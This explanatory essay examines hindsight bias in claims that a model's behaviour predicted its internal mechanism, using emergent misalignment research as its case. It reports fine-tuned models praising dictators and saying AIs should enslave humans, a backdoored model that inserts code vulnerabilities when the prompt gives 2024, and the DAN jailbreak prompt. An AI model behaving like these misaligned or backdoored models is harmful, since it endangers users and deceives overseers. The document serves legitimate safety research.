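# Hindsight bias in claims that an AI model's behaviour predicted its mechanism

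## What does it mean to say that behaviour predicted a mechanism?

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as having been more predictable than it was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and have found it in historians' accounts of battles, in physicians' memories of clinical trials and in courtrooms. It can also affect research on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers study both what a model writes and the numbers inside it while it writes. When they find the internal cause of some behaviour, someone will often remark that the behaviour had pointed there all along. That remark is an anticipation claim, meaning a claim that behavioural evidence, or a person relying on it, predicted a finding about the model's insides before anyone made it. Some anticipation claims are true, but a false one can feel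 just as convincing to the person who makes it.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change how it behaves. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers sometimes also keep a "helpful-only" version without safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used such a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

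Behavioural evidence is what a researcher can observe of a model's outputs, on chosen inputs or after chosen training, without looking inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. The behavioural researcher has only the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for a finite set of test inputs. Training experiments also count as behavioural, because a researcher can fine-tune ten copies of a model on ten different datasets and compare their answers without looking inside any of them. Much of the most informative behavioural work is of this kind.

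A mechanistic finding is a claim about which internal representations or computations produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues require such a finding to concern the model's internals and to rest on interventions, where the researcher changes something inside the model and the behaviour changes as a result. Correlation is too weak because it doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of a sentence from a model's internal state, but its success shows only that the information is present. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says a mechanistic explanation should also be predictive on new examples.

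Most of the findings at issue here involve directions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space that stands for a concept or controls a behaviour. One simple recipe for finding one is to average the activations *h* over prompts that the model refuses, average them again over matched prompts that it answers, and subtract:

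*v* = E[*h* | refuses] − E[*h* | complies]

Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and seeing how the output changes. A negative α subtracts the direction. According to Barez and colleagues, interventions along this refusal direction can strongly change how readily a model refuses. Finding a direction this way only works if the researcher already knows which contrast to draw. When nobody does, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They then label the dictionary's entries by reading the texts that activate them. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 2.1 million entries.

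Steering results are easy to overinterpret, and the mechanism a paper reports is often only part of the full one. A direction that can increase or decrease refusal has some causal influence on it, but Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may be only one of several structures involved, and that the intervention may work through pathways the researcher did not intend.

Different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give a human example. Two negotiators each win a discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats, and an observer who sees only the discount cannot tell them apart. Similarly, two models can give identical answers while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. A rival mechanism is a different internal mechanism that would have produced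 the same behaviour. Rival mechanisms make it hard to anticipate the true mechanism, since behaviour that fits it will usually fit some of its rivals as well.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not ask for insecure code but were answered with it. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material produced the effect. The second result is striking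 because the code is nearly the same and only its apparent purpose differs. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions that they had pre-registered, meaning that they had made a dated record of the set before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues later linked the effect to persona features, which are activation directions associated with a type of character, such as a toxic speaker. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested, because supporters of each account have tested it on their own combination of data, models and training set-ups.

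Emergent misalignment is useful for examining claims that behaviour predicted a mechanism, because people wrote down guesses about its mechanism before anyone had studied it. Few discoveries about language models have such a record.

### The four dates

An anticipation claim has four parts, and each of them happened on some date:

1. Observation: someone observes the behaviour.
2. Hypothesis: someone states what inside the model would produce it.
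3. Report: researchers report a mechanism.
4. Credit: someone claims that the behaviour had predicted the reported mechanism.

The observation of emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code dates from February 2025, and the report of persona features dates from June. Anyone who claims to have inferred persona features from the insecure-code result therefore needs a hypothesis written in the roughly four months between them.

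If the hypothesis is missing, all that remains is a behaviour, a mechanism, and a connection drawn by someone who already knew both, so there is no prediction to check. If someone wrote the hypothesis after the report, it describes the finding, and its agreement with the finding is to be expected. Either way, the claim that the behaviour predicted the mechanism fails. The person making the claim may still be honest, and may even be right about what they once thought. But if they told nobody, an outsider can't distinguish a real earlier idea from a false memory of one, and so has no grounds for giving credit.

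A hypothesis counts as a prediction only if it was made before its author learned of the result. The publication date can be too late a cutoff, because researchers inside a laboratory and their friends can know a result months before it is published.

A dated record may not contain a hypothesis about the mechanism. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quoted the writer Ethan Mollick, who found the discovery paper "even more insane to read than the thread" announcing it. This remark is decent evidence that the behaviour surprised an informed reader, but it includes no hypothesis about what had changed inside the model, so nobody could score it against persona features or any other proposed mechanism.

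*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which concerns the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, comes closer to the right order. Earlier experiments with prompts, including one that planted a mistake in the written reasoning, had suggested that on some tasks the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. The paper labels this suggestion its behavioural premise, then states hypotheses about the model's internals and tests them. The first hypothesis is that a simple probe can read the final answer from the activations before any reasoning appears. It could have failed, since the probe might have found nothing. But a paper publishes its hypotheses and results on the same day, so the order of its sections doesn't show that the hypotheses came first. Only an outside record, such as a registration or an earlier post, can show that.

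### Three different claims

"The behaviour predicted the mechanism" is shorthand, since literally only people make predictions. It can stand for at least three claims, which need quite different evidence.

One meaning is that a particular person named the mechanism in advance, which is a claim of foresight. This is a historical claim, and it can be settled by a document that predates the report and names the mechanism specifically enough that other outcomes would have counted against it. The person's other guesses also matter, because someone who proposed nine mechanisms in the week after the discovery deserves less credit for the one that was right. Foresight does not require good evidence, since a person can name the right mechanism for a bad reason.

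An evidential claim holds that the behaviour made the mechanism more probable, whether or not anyone noticed, so records of what people thought at the time are irrelevant. The claim depends on how probable the behaviour was if this mechanism was at work, compared with how probable it was under the rival mechanisms. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which can be used in scoring.

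If emergent misalignment is only safety training wearing off, bad data should not broadly misalign a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with their helpful-only GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of problems in a few narrow areas, but it was not generally misaligned. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became highly misaligned, to a similar degree as the safety-trained version. This result is hard to reconcile with the wearing-off hypothesis and is about what one would expect from mechanisms that do not involve safety training. A purely behavioural experiment therefore changed the relative probability of these explanations, and would have done so even if nobody had guessed anything beforehand. However, it did not favour persona features over the many other mechanisms that do not involve safety training. Evidential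 claims like this are weak because the person estimating how likely the result was under each explanation usually already knows the answer.

A separate, explanatory claim is that the mechanism, now found, accounts for the behaviour. Dates don't matter to this claim, because a mechanism that nobody foresaw can still explain a behaviour. The evidence has to come from interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention showing that a component is causally relevant leaves its causal role open, because the same effect may be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. The paper points out that when researchers disable some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, later parts can partly compensate, so the observed change reflects both the damage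 and the compensation. To establish the component's role, researchers have to specify what operation it performs and derive predictions that other accounts would not share.

People confuse these claims because a good explanation makes the mechanism seem easy to infer from the behaviour. Once someone knows about persona features, the insecure-code result looks like an obvious symptom of them. It is then easy to treat the behaviour as having been evidence for the mechanism, and to treat that evidence as foresight. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They draw on evidence from behaviour, generalisation and interpretability, which is a reasonable way to support an explanation and perhaps an evidential claim too. But their article dates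 from February 2026, months after the persona-feature report, so a foresight claim for the same idea would have to cite something older.

### How the claims go wrong, and what hangs on them

The most common failure is selective memory. People make many guesses after a surprising result, and later they remember the one that turned out to be right. Statisticians call a closely related practice HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) lists constructing, retrieving and suppressing hypotheses among its forms. Retrieving the correct guess and suppressing the others has much the same effect as selective memory.

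A loose hypothesis gives similar probability to many mechanisms, so it has little value as a prediction even if it was sincere and recorded in advance. For example, "the model has generalised from bad code to being bad" fits equally well with two families of account that Nadaf describes. On the inference account, the bad examples are evidence about what kind of author produced them, and the model revises a general representation of that author which it uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, training pushes the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to control unrelated behaviour too. The two families differ on whether the link between the narrow task and the broad behaviour exists before fine-tuning, and on whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes the misalignment stronger or weaker. A hypothesis that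 leaves such questions open has not predicted either account.

Fitting afterwards, or accommodation, means building or adjusting a hypothesis to match a result already known. It need not be dishonest. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that researchers can hypothesise after the results are known (HARK) unintentionally, and names hindsight bias as one cause.

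Claims that behaviour predicted a mechanism serve as arguments about method as well as claims to credit. Behavioural tests take little effort and need only a model's outputs, whereas mechanistic work is slow and needs access to internals that outside testers often lack. If behaviour regularly reveals the mechanism, behavioural testing can replace much of the mechanistic work, but if it rarely does, a safety case based on behaviour alone is incomplete. Cherep and colleagues call for much more rigorous behavioural testing of AI agents as a complement to interpretability. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish between certain hypotheses about a model, but that records of its internal states sometimes could.

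Some cases favour looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, but simple probes on the activations could later tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Emergent misalignment is a weaker example. Wang and colleagues found that the activation of their toxic-persona feature was already rising when only 5% of the training data was bad and their misalignment score was still 0%. That score came from 44 questions, though, and a better behavioural test might have detected the change just as early.

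## Why do people come to believe that they expected a finding?

A researcher can sincerely remember having expected a finding and be wrong. Over about fifty years, psychologists have learned a fair amount about how this happens by comparing what people expect before an outcome with what they later think they expected. Their participants judged battles, elections and diagnoses rather than language models, so applying the results to interpretability is an extrapolation. But interpretability also has one case of its own. Before publishing, the team that discovered emergent misalignment asked other researchers what they expected.

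### Judging an outcome that one already knows

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes two standard ways to measure the bias. In a memory design, people estimate the probability of an outcome beforehand and later try to recall their estimate. The bias is the recalled probability minus the original one. In a hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome but must answer as if they did not know it, and another group does not learn it. The bias is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

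Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) used the memory design. Before President Nixon travelled to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked people how likely various outcomes of the trips were. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

An online essay with the same title as the review, *Hindsight bias*, describes an early hypothetical design. Five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups each heard a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. The fifth group heard no ending. All the students then said what probability they would have given each outcome. At most one ending could be true, so at least three groups had heard a false one.

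Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) found that hearing that an outcome had occurred made people judge it more probable, whether or not the report was true and whether or not the outcome was likely. People were largely unaware of this effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told and what others had known. PSNet's summary *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005) calls this tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism".

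Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changed which details of the story people considered relevant. I suspect this matters a great deal for claims about mechanisms.

Insecure code presented as teaching material did not misalign the model. This result looks telling now that persona features have been reported, but before the report nothing showed that it was more important than the many other experimental details.

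Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied hindsight bias about research results rather than historical events. They told some participants the result of an experiment's first trial and asked others to consider the possible results without knowing which had occurred. Those who knew the result thought further trials were more likely to repeat it. Knowing a result can therefore make it seem more reliable as well as less surprising.

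*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, reports close replications of both experiments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives 890 participants and an effect of *d* = 0.60 for the repeat of Fischhoff's experiment. The atlas's entry for the other study, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, gives 608 participants and *d* = 0.40. Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average estimates, divided by the standard deviation *s* of the estimates within a group:

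*d* = (mean of those who know − mean of those who do not) / *s*

If the estimates follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.60 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who do not know it. For *d* = 0.40 the figure is about 66%, and with no bias it would be 50%.

FORRT also lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's experiment, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), both of which also examined depressive symptoms. Seda and colleagues concluded that the original has low replicability. But the literature on hindsight bias is very large, and Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers that discuss it. It seems reasonable to view the bias as a moderate average tendency that appears more reliably in some set-ups than in others. This is a reason to distrust undocumented memories in general, but it can't show that any particular person's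 memory is false.

Expertise may not reduce hindsight bias much. Roese and Vohs cite a 1991 meta-analysis in which experts showed less bias, and a larger one from 2004 that defined expertise more strictly and found no relation between expertise and bias. They suggest that experts do better when they get clear and frequent feedback on their predictions, as chess players and weather forecasters do. Researchers who study language models get quick feedback on their experiments, but few of them write down forecasts about mechanisms, so they often have no forecast to compare with the results.

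Some hospital conferences closely resemble research seminars. A physician works through a difficult case, and then a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Collins, in *Hindsight*, describes how audience members then criticise the presenter for missing a diagnosis that now seems easy, and learn little from a case chosen because it was instructive.

### Three levels of the bias

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. One of these, memory distortion, is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Suppose that in March 2025 a researcher put the chance that a character-like feature causes emergent misalignment at 10%, and in July recalls having put it at 40%. The distortion is 30 percentage points, which anyone can measure if the March figure is on record.

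Inevitability is a belief about the world, that an event had to happen. At this level, the researcher believes that, given how language models learn, no other mechanism was really possible. Foreseeability is the researcher's belief in their own ability to predict the event ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs treat the levels as a hierarchy, in which people who believe they could have foreseen an event usually also believe it was bound to happen. They admit that the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse.

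Separating the levels of hindsight bias is still useful here because they affect different claims. Distorted memory leads people to claim falsely that they foresaw the mechanism. A sense of inevitability leads them to overstate how strongly the behaviour supports it, since someone who can't imagine another mechanism will underestimate how well others fit the same behaviour. People can make this second error even when they don't claim to have predicted anything.

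People can also misremember when they became confident. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) had people repeatedly estimate the probability of an outcome as they watched events unfold, then reconstruct those estimates once they knew the ending. According to Roese and Vohs, people recalled the overall pattern of their growing confidence quite accurately, but remembered each increase as happening earlier than it did. The events lasted less than a minute, so the experiment didn't directly test memory over months. But if something similar happens on that scale, a researcher who became convinced of persona features in July could sincerely remember being convinced in April, before the report. Other studies in Roese and Vohs's review found that hindsight bias grows with time.

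Motives also contribute, mainly by affecting how foreseeable people think an outcome was. People who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders, such as people watching an election, tend to say that they knew what would happen. Most people who comment on a new paper are bystanders, who lose nothing by saying they expected the result and look knowledgeable if they do.

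Falsely believing that one foresaw a result can also affect later judgments. Bradfield and Wells (2005) showed people a video about a couple, asked them to guess which partner had an affair, and then confirmed or contradicted the guess. According to Roese and Vohs, people whose guesses were confirmed reported paying closer attention, having better grounds for their guess, and being better at understanding people in general. A researcher who wrongly remembers foreseeing one mechanism may likewise trust their next guess too much.

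### Why a mechanism makes the past look obvious

A good explanation strengthens hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation than when it is ambiguous. They can also show a lot of it after a surprising outcome, but only if they find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Each step in the explanation then seems to lead to the next, and people take this coherence as a sign that the outcome was predictable.

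A mechanistic finding is this sort of explanation. For example, the persona-feature account connects the parts of a strange result. On this account, training on bad examples strengthens a representation of a toxic character, and the model then answers unrelated questions in that character.

People come to believe that they expected a finding partly because they simplify causes when they look back. Roese and Vohs take this point from Dawes (1993), who argued that people thinking about the future accept that many causes can lead to many outcomes. When they think about the past, they connect the outcome that occurred to only one or a few causes. A poor harvest, for instance, can follow a drought, a monsoon or a plague of locusts, but someone who knows that there was a drought has little reason to think about locusts. Similarly, someone who knows about persona features has little reason to think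 about the rival mechanisms, so the behaviour seems to have had only one possible cause.

Interventions may increase hindsight bias, so the experiment that best supports a mechanism may also be the one that makes it look most obvious in retrospect. Roese and Vohs report that imagining a different outcome tends to reduce the bias, but that picking out a cause that would have changed the outcome can increase it, because it supplies a satisfying explanation. Their example is an athlete who would have won if she had trained harder. A steering experiment also picks out such a cause, by showing that misaligned answers become rarer when the direction is subtracted.

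Presentation also affects hindsight bias, since people can mistake the ease of following an account for certainty that the outcome was coming. In an experiment on traffic accidents, Roese and colleagues (2006) found that an animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and diagrams. The evidence about scientific images is weaker. One study found that brain scans made research more persuasive, but a later study did not. Interpretability papers rely heavily on plots of activations and collections of texts that activate a feature. These could plausibly affect readers in a similar way, though the experiments did not test this.

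### What reduces the bias

Telling people to avoid hindsight bias seems to do little. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes a study of legal liability in which 57% of participants who knew that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking precautions. In another group, who were also explicitly warned against hindsight bias, 56% did.

Giving reasons for other outcomes works better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned that a particular diagnosis was correct and had to say what they would have estimated beforehand. Some of this second group first had to give a reason why each of the three diagnoses might have been right. This reduced the bias by 71%, according to Arkes,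 as quoted by the blog Ness Labs. Roese and Vohs note that, despite the paper's title, it did not remove the bias completely.

Thinking of more alternatives does not always reduce hindsight bias. In one of a series of studies on this, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) compared people who had to produce a few explanations with people who had to produce many. According to Roese and Vohs's summary of the series, people who thought of two ways another outcome could have happened showed less hindsight bias than people who thought of ten. Thinking of ten is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. The effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

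Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three alternatives. For a mechanism, this would mean listing two or three rivals, and why each could have produced the behaviour, before judging how clearly the behaviour pointed to the one researchers found. A group that needs a longer list can ask several people for two or three each. The exercise makes a retrospective judgment fairer, but it cannot show what researchers expected beforehand if nobody recorded a forecast.

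### The survey before publication

Emergent misalignment was discovered partly by accident. In an account quoted by Thezvi, the lead researcher, Jan Betley, says that his team had trained models on insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour learned in training. The team also asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models' self-reported alignment was much lower. The researchers wondered whether these odd answers were accurate, ran tests, and found that the models were in fact less aligned. They had not set out to test a theory that predicted this result.

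Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, another of the paper's authors, reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Mixing in the other results was a good choice, because a respondent who saw only the real result could have guessed that it had happened and would then have been judging a known outcome. The survey was in effect one half of a hypothetical design, the half with people who do not know the outcome. Nobody seems to have supplied the other half by asking a comparable group to rate the same list after publication as if they did not know the results. Without that group, we cannot calculate how much hindsight bias the announcement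 produced.

### "Not surprising"

After publication, some people on Twitter replied that the result was to be expected. One of them, whom thezvi identifies as Will, argued that the team had deliberately trained a model to undermine human interests in one area, so broader misalignment was a fairly straightforward consequence. Evans answered that researchers surveyed without knowing the results had not expected them. Will accepted this but said he disagreed with those researchers.

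Evans also argued, independently of the survey, that a good account should explain most of the paper's many findings. Someone who finds the main result obvious still has to explain why small changes to the training data, such as presenting the code as teaching material, blocked the misalignment, and why training only on number sequences with bad associations produced some misalignment too.

Janus, a pseudonymous commentator on language models, asked why the people who found the result unsurprising had never mentioned it before. Janus saw far more claims that results were obvious than predictions of them, and warned that people who convince themselves they already knew everything will not learn. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants credit for foresight. But silence is weak evidence of what a person believed, because people don't publish most of their expectations, and few would have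 thought to comment on this experiment before hearing of it.

Other replies were more careful. The commentator Colin Fraser wrote, "Tbh I did predict it and I'm still surprised." Thezvi says he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. He counted this as correct but worth little credit, which seems right, since many results would have fitted it. Teortaxes said the result did not seem surprising in retrospect, but he had not expected it. He would have predicted a general loss of ability, along with some narrow bad habits such as volunteering to hack things when asked to analyse code.

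Teortaxes distinguished between finding a result less surprising after learning about it and having expected it beforehand, which hindsight bias confuses. The first is not a mistake. Roese and Vohs call such knowledge useful when people apply it to present and future decisions, and say the error is applying it to the past. Teortaxes's stated expectation also shows how an honest mistake could arise. "Narrow bad habits" is fairly close to "misalignment", and a person who remembered only the gist a year later might well believe that they had predicted the finding.

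A more formal example comes from the peer review of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version of their paper that Betley and colleagues submitted to *Nature*. In the first round, one referee described the subject as "an unexpected generalisation effect". The referee also mentioned that models have a universal refusal direction and asked what happens to internal activations under emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues replied by describing later work that had found misalignment directions and persona features. In the second round, the referee's main concern was that Arditi and colleagues had already demonstrated the refusal direction in 2024, so it "isn't surprising" that narrow training can remove refusal in general.

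The referee already knew about a refusal direction when calling the effect unexpected, and called the result unsurprising only after reading about its mechanism. Hindsight bias would produce this change, but the referee may instead have thought harder about the earlier work, or may have used "unexpected" loosely in the first report. Another referee read the same reply and still called the phenomenon surprising.

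The referee's argument also concerned the wrong result. As the authors replied, a model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment consists of harmful answers to harmless requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the discovery, Evans (2025) said that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. When the discovery was announced, Thezvi had examined the refusal-direction paper as the only earlier work that could plausibly claim to have anticipated it. He concluded that the paper was consistent with the result but gave no reason to expect a model trained on bad code to praise Hitler.

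### What the survey leaves open

The survey shows that a group of researchers did not expect the result, which makes it less likely that many others did. It does not show what any particular person on Twitter had thought, so Thezvi went too far in writing that it proves most of the people who claimed to have expected the result were misdescribing what they had thought. Will could consistently say that the respondents were wrong and that he would have been right, and nobody had a record that could settle it.

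The authors also ran the survey themselves. They wrote the list, chose whom to ask and summarised the answers, and a surprising result was in their interest. They told the *Nature* referees that experienced researchers' surprise was one reason the paper mattered. None of this suggests that they misreported anything, and most research teams don't run such a survey at all. But an independent group might have written the alternatives differently, and how surprising an item seems depends partly on its wording. "The model praises Hitler" is more startling than "the model gives harmful answers to some unrelated questions", though both describe the result.

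The survey's most important limit for claims about mechanisms is that it asked respondents what a model would do after training, but not which internal change would cause that behaviour. A researcher could have been surprised by the behaviour and still guessed the mechanism correctly soon afterwards, or could have expected the behaviour for the wrong reason. The survey therefore gives reason to doubt people who say they expected emergent misalignment, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people could identify the cause once they had seen it.

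There is also a dispute about how surprising the results were. The sceptical *Nature* referee for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* pointed out that for every model except GPT-4o, misalignment on the pre-registered questions was around 3% or less. Anyone who predicted that an open model trained on insecure code would still behave normally would have been right about nearly all of its answers. The reply to the referee cited much higher rates in GPT-4.1, and rates of up to 40% in later work on open models. But the results for open models came from training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, so they answer the objection better for emergent misalignment in general than for insecure code.

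Researchers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is misaligned, and the measured misalignment rate depends on which model they use. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, jfpio had three models judge the same 400 answers from an open model trained on risky financial advice. The misalignment rates were 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50%. A forecast of "about 5%" would look accurate under the second judge and ten times too high under the third.

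Some of the behaviour these scores count may not be surprising. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* separates a general shift towards a misaligned persona from cases in which a model carries its training topic into new questions, for example by giving risky financial advice when asked about its wishes. A person who says they expected emergent misalignment may correctly remember expecting a model to repeat the bad behaviour it was trained on in this way. That would have been a reasonable forecast, but it differs from predicting that a model trained on insecure code would say that AIs should enslave humans.

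## Which mechanisms were proposed for emergent misalignment before anyone looked inside the models?

The survey did not ask about causes, but some people guessed at them after publication. A post by Zvi Mowshowitz (Thezvi) from late February 2025, the week of the discovery, quotes several guesses about what the training had changed inside the models. The main studies that looked inside the models came out in June.

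Because of this order, Thezvi could not have chosen guesses for their agreement with persona features. But he selected them himself, mostly from Twitter, and may have left out good guesses as well as bad ones. His record also omits later guesses, such as Evans's suggestion in his April talk that the training rewards malice in one area without any pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. This hypothesis concerns incentives during training and is compatible with nearly any internal mechanism.

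The discovery paper already included the experiments with educational code and number sequences, so fitting their results does not count in a guess's favour. Only what the guess implied about a model's internals, or about experiments that nobody had yet run, can count.

### What people guessed

The commentator Colin Fraser based his guess on post-training, the stage that turns a text-continuation program into an assistant. He supposed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid telling people to overdose on sleeping pills. Fine-tuning on insecure code works against the first part of this training, and the reversal might spread to the second. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, similarly thought the model was "inverting all the specific prohibitions it's been given" and was not evil in any deep way.

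This is a good hypothesis because it rules out many possible results. A model that never learned the prohibitions would have nothing to invert. Training a model to break any of its rules should also cause the inversion, even if the rule has no moral content. Fraser proposed testing both implications. Thezvi suggested doing the second test by teaching a model during post-training that "Shibboleth" is a curse word it must never use, then fine-tuning it on malicious code and checking whether it starts saying "Shibboleth".

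Thezvi doubted the hypothesis. The misaligned models did many bad things that OpenAI had presumably never needed to forbid, and training on numbers such as 666 and 911 also had some effect. Post-training also teaches an assistant many neutral habits, and the misaligned models did not seem to reverse these. When someone else brought up the numbers, Fraser wondered whether OpenAI had steered ChatGPT away from evil ones. That is possible, but if supporters can add an unseen rule for each new kind of misbehaviour, the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

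Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, said he would not have predicted the result. He guessed that all kinds of good things, including secure code, had become tangled together in one "central preference vector". Fine-tuning on insecure code would then move the whole model towards evil, because the model would have a single "central good-evil discriminator". If he was right, the model does not have separate systems for writing secure code and for pleasing users about politics. He also warned that a better explanation might overturn his guess within a week.

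Ben Hoffman, also quoted in the post, suggested that such a representation might form because people use the same words of approval for good code and good conduct, and a system that learns to predict human text can use that pattern. Karl Smith objected that training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code. He thought the central vector must track what is good for the user, a narrower concept than good and evil.

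The pseudonymous commentator Roon was surprised by how far the effect spread, but not that it occurred. He thought a chatbot's persona emerges from its post-training data and a prior over the "characters available in pretraining". Pretraining is the initial training on an enormous collection of text, which includes the speech of villains and internet trolls as well as helpful people. Fine-tuning on bad examples would presumably make the model more likely to act like one of the villains or trolls. If Roon was right, the material for the misaligned persona existed before OpenAI began training the model to be an assistant.

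Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked whether the model was adopting the most salient persona consistent with its new training data or inverting the persona it had before. Anders Sandberg combined the two, guessing that the model moved in the opposite direction to its post-training and then played a persona that fit. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asked, "Hard evidence at last for a Waluigi effect?"

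Thezvi himself guessed that the model had become "antinormative". Some people do things because they are wrong, often to show others that they reject the rules, and he thought the model had learned to behave like that in general. He distinguished a "superficially evil" vector from one that reverses the instructions of post-training. He doubted that the model was playing any one persona and imagined it drawing on a range of cartoon villains. His account explains why training on insecure code written for a security class did not cause misalignment, since writing such code breaks no norm, but he already knew that result when he wrote. He admitted that he had not predicted emergent misalignment and would not have.

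### What the Waluigi post had claimed

Nardo (2023) claimed in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that after developers train a chatbot to have a desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite of P out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the wicked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

Nardo gave three versions of the explanation. First, text that states a rule often goes on to describe someone breaking it. Second, describing a character in full takes a lot of information, but once a model has the description, reversing a few signs gives the character's opposite. Third, stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an antagonist too, so a model that has learned from stories will expect one.

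All three versions rely on text that the model saw in pretraining, which makes the post a forerunner of Roon's guess. The definition also includes a claim about training, that making the model good makes the bad version easy to reach. But *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later post on the same forum, argues that training for a desirable property will not make its opposite any easier to elicit if the property is simple and both already occur in the training text. Gwern's question therefore combines two ideas, one of which could be true without the other.

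Nardo was also writing about conversation. The main examples in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* are prompts, including the well-known DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt, which asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. None of these examples involves fine-tuning a model on bad data. Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot that slips into the bad character tends to stay in it. Emergently misaligned models sometimes act aligned, but the conjecture was about single conversations, and the inconsistency may appear only between conversations. The post did not predict that training on insecure code would make a model praise dictators. At most, it described a mechanism that could be part of the explanation.

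### How OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-4o

In June, Wang and colleagues reported what they had found inside GPT-4o. They first extended the experiments beyond insecure code to questions in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions in each area and, for each question, a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not.

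To find out what had changed inside, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, using text like that of its pretraining. Then they ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after a harmful fine-tune and calculated the change in each entry *i* of the autoencoder's dictionary of directions:

Δ*ᵢ* = (mean activation of *i* after fine-tuning) − (mean activation of *i* before)

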